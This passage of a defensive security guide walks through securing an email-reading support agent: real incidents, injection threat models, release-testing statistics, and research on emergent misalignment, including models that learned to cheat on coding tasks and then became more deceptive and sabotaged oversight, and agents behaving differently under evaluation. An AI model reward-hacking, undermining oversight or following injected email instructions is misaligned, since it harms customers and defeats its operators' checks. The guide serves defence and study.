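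At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee edited the prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok then answered questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, Newsday (2025) reported. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its prompt review process. The remarks stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI fixed the problem that day but did not explain the technical details.

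xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor replies around the clock. In July, however, an update to other code brought a set of old instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Reviewing only the main prompt file could miss such a change, so the shop's version record contains a hash of the complete instructions that the harness assembles.

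**Claude's servers, August and September 2025.** Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs its models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own services on 16 September.
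- On 25 August, a wrong setting made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most likely token. Anthropic rolled the code back model by model between 4 and 12 September.

Benchmarks, safety tests and a trial on a small group had all missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Tests can also miss rare faults by chance. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a test of 100 requests has about a 45% chance of missing it. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A customer who had pinned the model's version would have seen no change in the version number.

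**postmark-mcp (September 2025).** This MCP server let agents send email through the delivery company Postmark, which had no part in it. An impostor published it on npm and released 15 harmless versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The security company Koi discovered the backdoor and found that one added line blind-copied every email to the impostor's server.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of postmark-mcp to 15 September and the malicious one to no later than 17 September, so the package was harmless for only about two days. Koi, however, described it as a tool that developers had come to trust and put its downloads at 1,500 a week. Koi also argues that developers often install MCP servers outside their companies' inventories and supplier reviews, in which case no one would check an update.

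The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, and it was gone from npm by 25 September. Installed copies kept sending emails to the attacker until their users removed them. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had emailed.

The shop waits seven days before installing routine updates, but that wait might have ended just before the package disappeared. Its engineers now also read every changed line in any package that handles customer data. Limiting network access would not have stopped this theft, because the copies went out through Postmark's legitimate service. The shop's mail sender would have blocked the copies, as long as it checks every recipient, including blind copies.

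Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about its coding agent to three changes outside the model's weights.

| Change | In effect | How Anthropic undid it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Restored a higher default |
| Deleted old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Corrected the code |
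| Told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer | 16 to 20 April | Removed the instruction |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but it caused a 3% drop on one test in a broader set run later. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes individual lines to measure their effect.

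Most of these faults made answers worse and did not create an obvious security hole. But the same kinds of change could weaken a model's resistance to prompt injection, which users would be less likely to notice than worse answers.

### One change and its risk review

Customers sometimes tell the shop that they need a parcel by a certain date. The agent's replies ignore the date because the quarantined model's form has no field for it. The head of customer service asks the engineers to add one, and the change becomes release 42.

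The written request states the reason for the change, the parts it affects and how to undo it. An engineer who didn't write the change then considers what a hostile sender could do with the new field. Free text could carry a persuasive message to the privileged model, so the field accepts only a date within the next 60 days or a blank. This limits an attacker to 61 possible values, or about 6 bits of information. The refund service never reads the field, so a false date can't affect a payment.

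The reviewer also finds that the privileged model might generate a promise to deliver by the customer's date, which the shop may be unable to guarantee. The engineers add an instruction against such promises and a test for them.

ETSI's provision 5.4.1-2 says developers should treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of a model and repeat the security testing and evaluation. The standard doesn't define "major". The shop considers a change major if it affects the weights, tools, permissions or what untrusted text can pass through the form, so release 42 must go through the full release gate.

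A written rule would not have stopped xAI's employee, so in the shop only the deployment software can change the live system. It accepts only releases with a passing test report and a second person's approval.

### Testing when outputs vary

The release gate has different tests for ordinary code and models. The refund service should always give the same decision for the same request, so failing to refuse even one forbidden request in the test set blocks the release. A model's outputs vary, so the engineers run many trials and estimate how often it fails.

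Suppose n independent attacks all fail. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is why 300 failed attacks were enough to support a claim that the attack success rate was below 1% when the shop was choosing a model. If one attack succeeds, the same claim takes about 470 trials, and if two succeed, about 630.

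A different calculation applies when engineers want to know whether a new release is worse than the old one. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two attack success rates, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

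The first z value sets how often the test raises a false alarm when the versions are equally good. For a two-sided 5% level it is 1.96. The second sets the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For 80% power it is 0.84. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,140.

With only 300 trials per version, the test would miss this doubling about 70% of the time. At 3 cents per email, 1,140 trials per version cost the shop about $68 in total, so there is little reason to run fewer.

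For release 42, the engineers first measure how often hidden text in an email changes a value in the form. This happens in 23 of 1,140 trials with release 41 and 27 with release 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that alone wouldn't show that the new release is safe, since a small test rarely finds a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.6, which excludes a rise of two points. No attack with release 42 leads to a forbidden payment or disclosure, which gives an upper bound of about 0.26% on the rate of such attacks.

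These figures assume independent trials. If the engineers run 114 different emails ten times each, the ten results for one email tend to agree. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,140 trials give about as much information as 207 independent ones. The shop therefore uses a different email for almost every trial.

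Testing many measures at once also causes false alarms. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The engineers decide before testing which measures can block a release, so that nobody can dismiss an awkward result afterwards.

Adaptive attackers weaken these bounds much more, because they don't pick attacks at random from the shop's test set. If 999 of 1,000 possible wordings never work and one always does, a test of 300 wordings drawn at random with replacement would miss the working one about 74% of the time. A test that missed it would correctly suggest that the average success rate is below 1%, but an attacker who found that wording could succeed every time.

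Engineers can introduce a similar error by adjusting a prompt until it passes a fixed set of attacks. The shop therefore reserves some attacks for the final test and adds new ones for every release. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so test emails should look like real ones. Even with these precautions, 3/n is not a guarantee against a determined attacker, so the shop keeps its refund limits in place whatever the test results.

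### Limited rollout, monitoring and rollback

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each phase, and using continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand or reduce both. The shop first runs release 42 on copies of incoming emails with its tools disconnected. It then gives the release to a random 5% of customers for three days, to 25% for a week and finally to everyone.

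Small rollouts mainly catch common faults. At 400 emails a day, the first stage covers about 60 emails. A fault that affects one email in 100 has a 55% chance of not appearing in any of them. Catching rare but serious failures therefore still requires the larger tests before release.

The engineers set the conditions for rollback in advance. They roll back immediately after any disclosure of another customer's data, or if more than 3% of the replies that staff check contain a wrong statement. The engineer on duty can roll back without asking a manager.

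On the second day, staff find four replies that apologise for deadlines the customers never mentioned. One customer had written "ordered on 11/12", meaning 12 November. The quarantined model parsed this as 11 December and entered it as the date the customer needed the parcel. The harness accepted the date because it was within the next 60 days. The test emails had all spelled out the month, so the release gate did not detect the fault.

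Release 41 is still installed, so the engineer can switch everyone back to it within a minute. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but restoring old software doesn't undo what the new version did, so staff write to the four customers. Release 42 saved case notes with a date field that release 41 doesn't recognise, but the engineers had already checked that release 41 ignores it.

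A rollback also must not restore an old weakness. If the shop has cancelled a key, withdrawn a permission or fixed a vulnerable package since release 41, those changes must remain in place. The deployment software therefore keeps permissions and credentials outside the rollback, and the engineers apply security fixes to the previous release as well as the current one.

Behaviour can also drift, or change gradually without a new release. For example, customers may start asking different questions, or the provider may change its servers. ETSI recommends monitoring performance over time for sudden and gradual changes that could affect security. The shop sends the same 50 test emails through a copy of the live system every day, with payments and outgoing mail disconnected. If the system normally handles 96% correctly, the engineers expect about 14 failures among 350 tests in a week. They investigate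 if there are more than 25, which would rarely happen by chance. If the version record hasn't changed, they suspect that the provider changed something.

Daily tests of this kind might have let Anthropic's customers notice the faults of August 2025. Anthropic responded by planning to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and said it still needs reports from users.

### Why narrow fine-tuning needs broad retesting

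Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. If staff write 300 new sample replies and fine-tune an agent on them to make its tone brisker, testing only the tone could miss such changes.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

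In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so the examples that human reviewers are more likely to miss may also be more harmful.

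Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without example answers, using reinforcement learning that gave wrong answers high scores. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A test for openly malicious answers could miss these changes.

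Two explanations of emergent misalignment involve patterns that the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in a fine-tuned one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that blocking a related set of patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference. Three attempts to edit the weights after training failed to remove the tendency.

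It is less clear whether ordinary text written by people has the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on selected web documents about villains, domination and similar subjects did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues saw emergent misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

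Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result with human answers to chemistry questions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The question-and-answer format may partly explain why the results differ from those Vetter and colleagues got with documents, but neither study establishes this. The shop's sample replies also pair a customer's message with an answer, so it is little reassurance that people wrote them.

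Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment varies greatly between questions. A fine-tuned model might score 99 for harmlessness on one question and 73 on another. They used up to 1,414 questions and generated 50 or 100 answers to each. A test that asks only a handful of questions, once each, could easily miss misalignment.

Further training can repair the damage, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But in an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which covers models that also process images, harmless training reduced a misalignment score only from 95 to 55. Fine-tuning a safe model on just 100 harmless examples can even severely weaken its safety training, according to earlier findings cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*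 (2026).

After any fine-tuning, including an attempted repair, the shop therefore repeats the whole release gate. It also asks the model several hundred questions unrelated to customer support, 50 times each. At a tenth of a cent per answer, 300 questions cost $15. Two employees also check the sample replies for subtle errors, such as telling customers they have no right to a refund when they do.

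### Fast patching or full retesting

The shop's full release gate and rollout take nearly two weeks. That is too slow if attackers already know how to exploit a flaw in the program that opens emails, but installing an untested patch could break something else.

Whether to test a patch before deploying it depends on the expected cost of each option. If h is the chance of a successful attack per day, t the number of days testing would take and L the loss from an attack, waiting costs about h × t × L. If q is the chance that the patch is faulty and D the damage it would do, patching immediately costs about q × D. For example, if an attack has a 2% chance per day and would cost $50,000, waiting ten days costs about $10,000 on average. If the patch has a 5% chance of causing $4,000 of damage, patching immediately costs $200 on average.

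When a new model fixes no known flaw, delaying it does almost no harm, so running the full set of checks before release is clearly worthwhile. The shop uses these rules for the cases it expects.

| Change | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix in ordinary code | Code tests and 100 test emails, about 30 minutes | Full gate within two days |
| Removal of a tool or permission | A check that the system still runs | Review of any tasks that now fail |
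| Emergency prompt edit | Code tests, 100 test emails and 300 attacks | Automatic expiry after three days unless it passes the full gate |
| New model or weights | Full gate and staged rollout | Daily test emails |

Prompt edits are tempting in an emergency because they take effect quickly, as OpenAI's edit did before the GPT-4o rollback. But even a short instruction can do damage that narrow tests miss, as Anthropic's word limit did. Giving a hurried edit an expiry date keeps it from becoming permanent by default.

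The shop can often avoid choosing between an untested fix and a known flaw by turning off the affected function. If a flaw affects only attachments, the mail collector can hold emails with attachments while the engineers test the patch. Customers wait longer, but no one can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

ETSI requires developers to provide security updates where possible, and operators to pass them on to end-users. Provision 5.2.3-4 also requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model. This duty applies to model updates, so it needn't delay an urgent fix to ordinary code. The shop announces a new model on its support page a week before the first customers get it, and explains any change in how it uses their data.

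### Retirement and disposal

When a provider withdraws a model, its customers must make a major change on the provider's schedule. They also cannot roll back to earlier releases that used the model, because those releases stop working on the same day.

Suppose the model company gives the shop 90 days' notice. The engineers spend the first 30 days fine-tuning a replacement on the stored sample replies and testing it. The old prompts may not work as well with the new model, since models can respond differently to the same instruction. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much wordier than its predecessor, which led to the word limit that went wrong. The staged rollout takes the next ten days, leaving about 50 days when the shop can still return to the old model.

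If the replacement fails the gate, the deadline does not justify lowering the pass mark. The shop can switch to its web form and have staff answer the remaining emails. It would need the same fallback immediately after a withdrawal without notice, so the engineers test it twice a year.

Retired systems can still leak data or give attackers access. ETSI's end-of life requirements, in section 5.5.1, cover two cases, and an organisation must involve the data custodians in both. When it transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model, it must securely dispose of these assets. When it decommissions a model or system, it must securely delete the applicable data and configuration details.

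For its old model, the shop proceeds in this order:

1. Engineers cancel the API keys and access tokens that only the old system used, and remove it from the registry of agents.
2. The staff in charge of customer records decide what the shop must keep. They retain the logs for the usual period, along with the version records, which contain no customer data.
3. Engineers delete the fine-tuned model and the training files from the provider's account. They ask the provider to confirm the deletion, including when its backups will expire, because the shop can't check this itself.
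4. They delete unused settings, search indexes and copies of case notes from the shop's own servers and test systems.
5. A week later, someone tries the old credentials and addresses to make sure that none still works.

The first step comes before the deletions because an attacker can use a forgotten key even after the model is gone. The second step matters because deleting everything at once could destroy evidence of an undiscovered attack.

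Moving data from an AI system to its replacement can also transfer security issues, which is the reason ETSI gives for its rule on transfers. If an attacker had planted a false statement in a case note, copying all the notes would pass it to the new model. The shop therefore keeps the notes' source labels and rechecks the free-text fields before the transfer. It rebuilds the search index from the approved help articles instead of copying the old index.

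## Matching mitigations to risks

The shop's engineers have added controls to the support agent one component at a time. They don't yet know whether those controls cover every serious risk, or how much risk remains. To find out, they use threat modelling, which means working out how someone could attack a system or how it could fail, then deciding what to do about each possibility.

### From data flows to scores

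Methods of threat modelling differ in detail, but most include these steps.

1. **Draw the data flows.** The engineers draw every component and every path between components, including the paths that updates take.
2. **Mark the trust boundaries.** They add every boundary to the drawing.
3. **List the threats.** At each boundary, they consider what someone on the less trusted side could do. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The engineers add faults that need no attacker, such as a bad model update.
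4. **Rate impact and likelihood.** They estimate the loss from one incident and how often such incidents would happen.
5. **Assign controls.** They look separately for controls that prevent the incident, detect it and limit its damage.
6. **Name an owner and a test.** One person answers for each risk, and a test shows whether its controls work.
7. **Record the residual risk.** Someone with authority over the budget accepts what remains, in writing.

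The shop's drawing looks like this, with a double bar at each trust boundary.

```
sender ‖ mail collector ‖ harness ‖ quarantined model ‖ form ‖ privileged model
account records, case notes, help articles, delivery company ‖ harness
privileged model ‖ refund service ‖ payment company
privileged model ‖ mail sender ‖ customer
model company, package stores ‖ release gate ‖ live system
```

Engineers easily overlook the update path because it carries no customer email. Attackers used it to distribute malicious versions of Nx and postmark-mcp.

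The shop scores impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, rounding up.

| Score | Loss from one incident | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $100 | Once in 100 years |
| 2 | Up to $1,000 | Once in 10 years |
| 3 | Up to $10,000 | Once a year |
| 4 | Up to $100,000 | 10 times a year |
| 5 | Up to $1 million | 100 times a year |

Many companies multiply the two scores. The shop adds them, because each step on either scale is a factor of ten and

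log<sub>10</sub>(loss × frequency) = log<sub>10</sub>(loss) + log<sub>10</sub>(frequency).

A total of S therefore means an expected loss of up to 10<sup>S − 2</sup> dollars a year. For example, losing $100 a hundred times a year costs as much as losing $10,000 once a year, and both add up to 6. Multiplication would give 5 for one and 9 for the other.

### The shop's risk table

The first score for each risk is for the original agent, in which one model has every tool, without any of the controls listed beside that risk. The engineers estimated all the scores.

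| Risk | Score before | Prevents | Detects | Limits damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 5 | Staff write the examples; no training on conversations | Hash checks; broad tests after fine-tuning | Refund policy in ordinary code |
| Injected email | 7 | The model that reads email has no tools; strict form | Warning after three refused refund requests | One refund per order, under $50; $1,000 a day |
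| Leaked customer records | 7 | Ordinary code supplies the customer number; labels block other readers | Staff check a sample of replies | One customer's data per session; 60 replies an hour |
| Stolen or over-broad token | 7 | Narrow scope; signature from the harness on every request | Alerts on refused calls | Five-minute lifetime |
| Runaway cost | 6 | Limit on emails from each sender | Alert at half the daily budget | Ten calls and 20 cents per email |
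| Malicious tool update | 7 | Pinned versions; engineers read changed lines | Comparison with the approved version record | Network allowlist; mail sender checks every recipient |
| Faulty model change | 6 | Release gate | Daily test emails | Rollout to 5% of customers; rollback |
| False claim of damage | 7 | Order must be recent and the customer's own | Staff check a sample of photos | One refund per order, under $50; $1,000 a day |
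| False statement in an article or note | 6 | Second reviewer; notes in fixed fields | Logs link replies to passages | One customer per note; expiry dates |
| Malicious attachment | 7 | Prompt security fixes | Alerts on blocked connections | Virtual machine that the shop destroys after each batch |

A rough formula shows why the three kinds of control need separate columns. If attackers make a attempts a year, prevention misses a share m of them, each successful attack costs r dollars a minute for t minutes, and a hard limit stops the loss at C dollars, then

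annual loss ≈ a × m × min(r × t, C).

Prevention lowers m, detection lowers t and limits lower C. Suppose fraudsters start 20 refund attacks a year, a tenth of them get past prevention, and each of those costs $600 a minute. Without a limit, an attack that staff took three hours to notice and stop would cost $108,000. With the $1,000 daily limit, the expected loss is 20 × 0.1 × $1,000, or $2,000 a year.

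Prevention matters most for leaked records because the shop can't recall an address once it has sent it. The hourly limit on replies only keeps one leak from becoming thousands.

| Risk | Owner | Test | Score after | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Model engineer | Alter one example; training must stop | 4 | The model company's data may hide a backdoor |
| Injected email | Harness engineer | 1,140 hostile emails for each major release | 5 | An attacker can choose any value the form permits |
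| Leaked customer records | Head of customer records | Log in as one test customer and ask for another's data | 5 | A wrong label or a faulty lookup could expose a record |
| Stolen or over-broad token | Security engineer | Use a copied token from another computer | 4 | An intruder inside the harness can still use it |
| Runaway cost | Harness engineer | Send an email designed to cause endless calls | 4 | Many senders together could delay honest customers |
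| Malicious tool update | Security engineer | Give the installer a package with a wrong hash | 5 | A reviewer may overlook a malicious line |
| Faulty model change | Model engineer | Practise a rollback every quarter | 5 | Rare faults may appear only after full release |
| False claim of damage | Head of customer service | Claim twice for one order | 6 | The shop pays some dishonest customers |
| False statement in an article or note | Head of customer service | Try to publish without a second approval | 4 | A reviewer may believe a convincing falsehood |
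| Malicious attachment | Security engineer | Try to reach the customer database from the virtual machine | 4 | The hypervisor may have an unknown flaw |

The largest remaining risk is false refund requests from customers, which involve no attack on the AI. If customers make 20 refund requests a day averaging $30, and 1% are false, the shop loses about $2,200 a year. Reviewing every request at 50 cents each would cost $3,650 a year and catch perhaps half of the fraud, so the head of operations accepts the loss.

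A company can also reduce a residual risk further, avoid it by removing a function, or transfer it to an insurer. Transfer may be less reliable than it looks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares AI threats with named insurance products and sorts the threats by whether a policy expressly covers them, excludes them or doesn't mention them. The shop would have to ask its insurer in writing whether a payment that a deceived model requested counts as fraud, a computer fault or neither.

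The head of operations signs the table and schedules a review for six months later. The review happens sooner if an incident occurs or the agent's permissions change.

### Raising the refund limit to $500

The head of customer service now asks for a refund limit of $500, ten times the current limit. A tenfold rise in the possible loss adds one point to the score of every risk that can end in a refund. The other scores stay the same, because a leaked address or a malicious attachment would do the same harm as before.

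| Risk | $50 limit | $500 limit, no new controls | $500 limit, staff approve refunds over $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Injected email | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Stolen or over-broad token | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Faulty model change | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| False claim of damage | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Staff approval lowers the score of each of the first four risks by one point only if staff reject at least nine in ten refund requests that no customer made. The shop already measures this rejection rate with its monthly fake requests. False claims stay at 7 because a reviewer catches only about half of them, and halving a loss lowers its score by 0.3.

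Approval is still worth its cost. On the shop's earlier estimates of fraud and review costs, reviewing a refund saves more than it costs when the refund is above $100. If larger refunds attract twice as much fraud, that threshold falls to $50, where the shop already planned to start requiring approval. If customers request five larger refunds a day, averaging $250, and 2% of the requests are false, fraud would cost about $9,100 a year without reviews. Reviews would cost $900 a year and prevent half of that loss.

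The daily limit also has to change, because two refunds of $500 would use up the full $1,000. The engineers keep the $1,000 limit for automatic refunds and add a separate limit of $3,000 a day for approved ones. This raises the most the shop can lose to refunds in a day from $1,000 to $4,000, and the head of operations has to sign off on the increase.

### Catalogues of risks and controls

Engineers can overlook threats they have never encountered, so many check their own table against a published catalogue. The main catalogues differ in what they list.

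The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists of ten risks. The list for LLM applications covers models that work as components of other software, and the list for agentic applications covers models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP considers each list incomplete without the other, so the shop needs both.

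MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups these techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project moved to monthly releases in 2026 and gained a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones.

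NIST starts from the defender's side, with a general catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts some of these controls for a particular use. NIST (2026) planned five publications on AI, the last of which, 8605D, covers agents. It assumes that an organisation already has the full set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which a company with five engineers probably doesn't.

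| Catalogue | Purpose | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Rank the main risks | 2026 edition, August 2026 |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | Identify the main risks of agents | First edition, December 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Describe attackers' techniques | Monthly releases; 84 techniques in November 2025 and more since |
| NIST control overlays | Select and adapt security controls | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026; no draft yet for agents |
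| Singapore's guidance on agentic AI | Help system owners choose measures | Addendum of June 2026, for public consultation |

NIST aimed to issue the first drafts for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project by the middle of 2026. The project page, updated on 20 October, listed nothing later than the January outline. NIST renamed the project that day to follow an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents.

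Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote its guidance for system owners. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds to guidelines from 2024, which set out principles for the whole life cycle, and to a companion guide of practical measures that owners may consider.

### One injected email in five catalogues

The shop's engineers look up the email with the hidden request for another customer's address.

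| Catalogue | Closest entries |
|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | LLM01 Prompt Injection, with LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure for the result and LLM03 Excessive Agency for the powers it exploits |
| OWASP, agentic applications | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, and ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation if the agent misuses a tool it may legitimately call |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
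| NIST | From the predictive AI outline: AC-06 Least Privilege, SI-10 Information Input Validation and SC-07(10) Prevent Exfiltration |
| CSA | Measures for system owners in the agentic addendum and companion guide |

The entries all recommend limiting what the agent can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, like David C, advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model, and to restrict its actions and where its output can go. NIST's outline applies least privilege to users, services, models and pipelines.

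An ATLAS code identifies the attacker's method, which helps when the shop reports an incident or searches for similar ones. An OWASP entry explains the weakness and suggests remedies. An auditor can check a NIST control, but it can mislead an engineer who applies it too literally. For example, input validation normally means rejecting malformed data, but an email containing an injected prompt is well formed. In the shop's design, the useful validation happens later, when the harness checks the quarantined model's form.

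Tables that match entries in one catalogue to entries in another save work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. But the entries rarely correspond exactly. *SoK* (2026) matched attacks on agents to the 2025 OWASP list and to ATLAS. It describes its mappings as conceptual and notes that the OWASP list had no category for agent memory or for messages between agents.

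A shared label can also lead an engineer to the wrong control. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examined five documented attacks and found that attacks with the same OWASP label needed defences that didn't overlap. At the shop, a hidden line in today's email and an instruction planted in a case note last month both count as prompt injection, but the quarantined model defends against the first and the rules for writing notes defend against the second. An engineer who listed only the quarantined model as the control for prompt injection would leave the notes unprotected.

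### How well the lists match real incidents

OWASP tested its 2026 list for LLM applications against incident data. Invicti reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A practitioner vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

The most useful disagreements between the two sources were about prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams defending against it so hard that few clean attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice or report attacks. Misinformation, meaning wrong output that someone or something acts on, ranked near the top in the incident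 data and near the bottom in the vote. The shop's table has no row for it. After seeing this result, the engineers decide that the faulty-change row already covers wrong replies, and they add a weekly check of whether replies match the refund policy.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and both sources supported the change. SC Media reported a similar pattern in OWASP's review of incidents from early 2026, where many risks came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than conventional software bugs.

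A company can't take its likelihood scores from incident counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns codes from the OWASP agentic list to 451 records, and one record can have several codes. It states that the codes are an index of how incidents happened, not a measure of severity or real-world risk. A registry also can't show how many agents ran without an incident, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

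*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored how well 16 frameworks address 193 threats to agent systems. It rated each framework on every threat from 1 (minimal guidance) to 3 (a direct and specific mitigation).

| Framework | At least moderate guidance | Direct and specific mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security guidance | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

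The best framework therefore gave specific help with about 28 of the 193 threats. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a broader document than the overlays, reached 48.7% on the looser measure. The result depends on the researchers' own list of threats and their reading of each document, and it covers guidance, not incidents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) instead searched incident reports and research papers for threats missing from ATLAS, which has grown considerably since.

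There is much less evidence on adoption. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its new list in the first 48 hours, but a download doesn't show that anyone changed a permission. None of these studies measured how many companies use the recommended controls, or how often those controls stopped an attack.

### What three layers are worth

Nearly every catalogue recommends defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and sets out the arithmetic. If layer i misses a share m<sub>i</sub> of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all of them is

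m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> × … × m<sub>n</sub>.

Three filters that each miss 10% of hostile emails would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so ten out of 10,000 would reach the agent.

Independence means that an email which fools one filter is no more likely than any other to fool the next. Real filters seldom behave that way. For two filters that each miss a share m, the chance that both miss is

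m<sup>2</sup> + φm(1 − m),

where φ is the correlation between their failures. With m = 10%, the filters together miss 1% if φ is 0, 3.7% if φ is 0.30 and 7.75% if φ is 0.75. In the last case, the second filter hardly helps.

Correlation arises when some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose one hostile email in ten contains no suspicious wording, only a plausible false fact, and each filter misses 80% of such emails. If each filter misses about 2.2% of the rest, its overall miss rate is still 10%. But the three filters together now miss

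0.1 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> + 0.9 × 0.022<sup>3</sup> ≈ 5.1%,

about 50 times the figure for independent filters. An attacker who discovers which kind works will send only that kind, and 51% of those emails will get through.

The same thing happens whenever difficulty varies. Let m(X) be the chance that a filter misses a randomly chosen attack X. If three equally good filters share no other cause of failure, then

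E[m(X)<sup>3</sup>] ≥ (E[m(X)])<sup>3</sup>.

The left side is the true share of attacks that get through, and the right side is the share predicted by multiplying the average miss rates. They are equal only if every attack is equally hard to catch.

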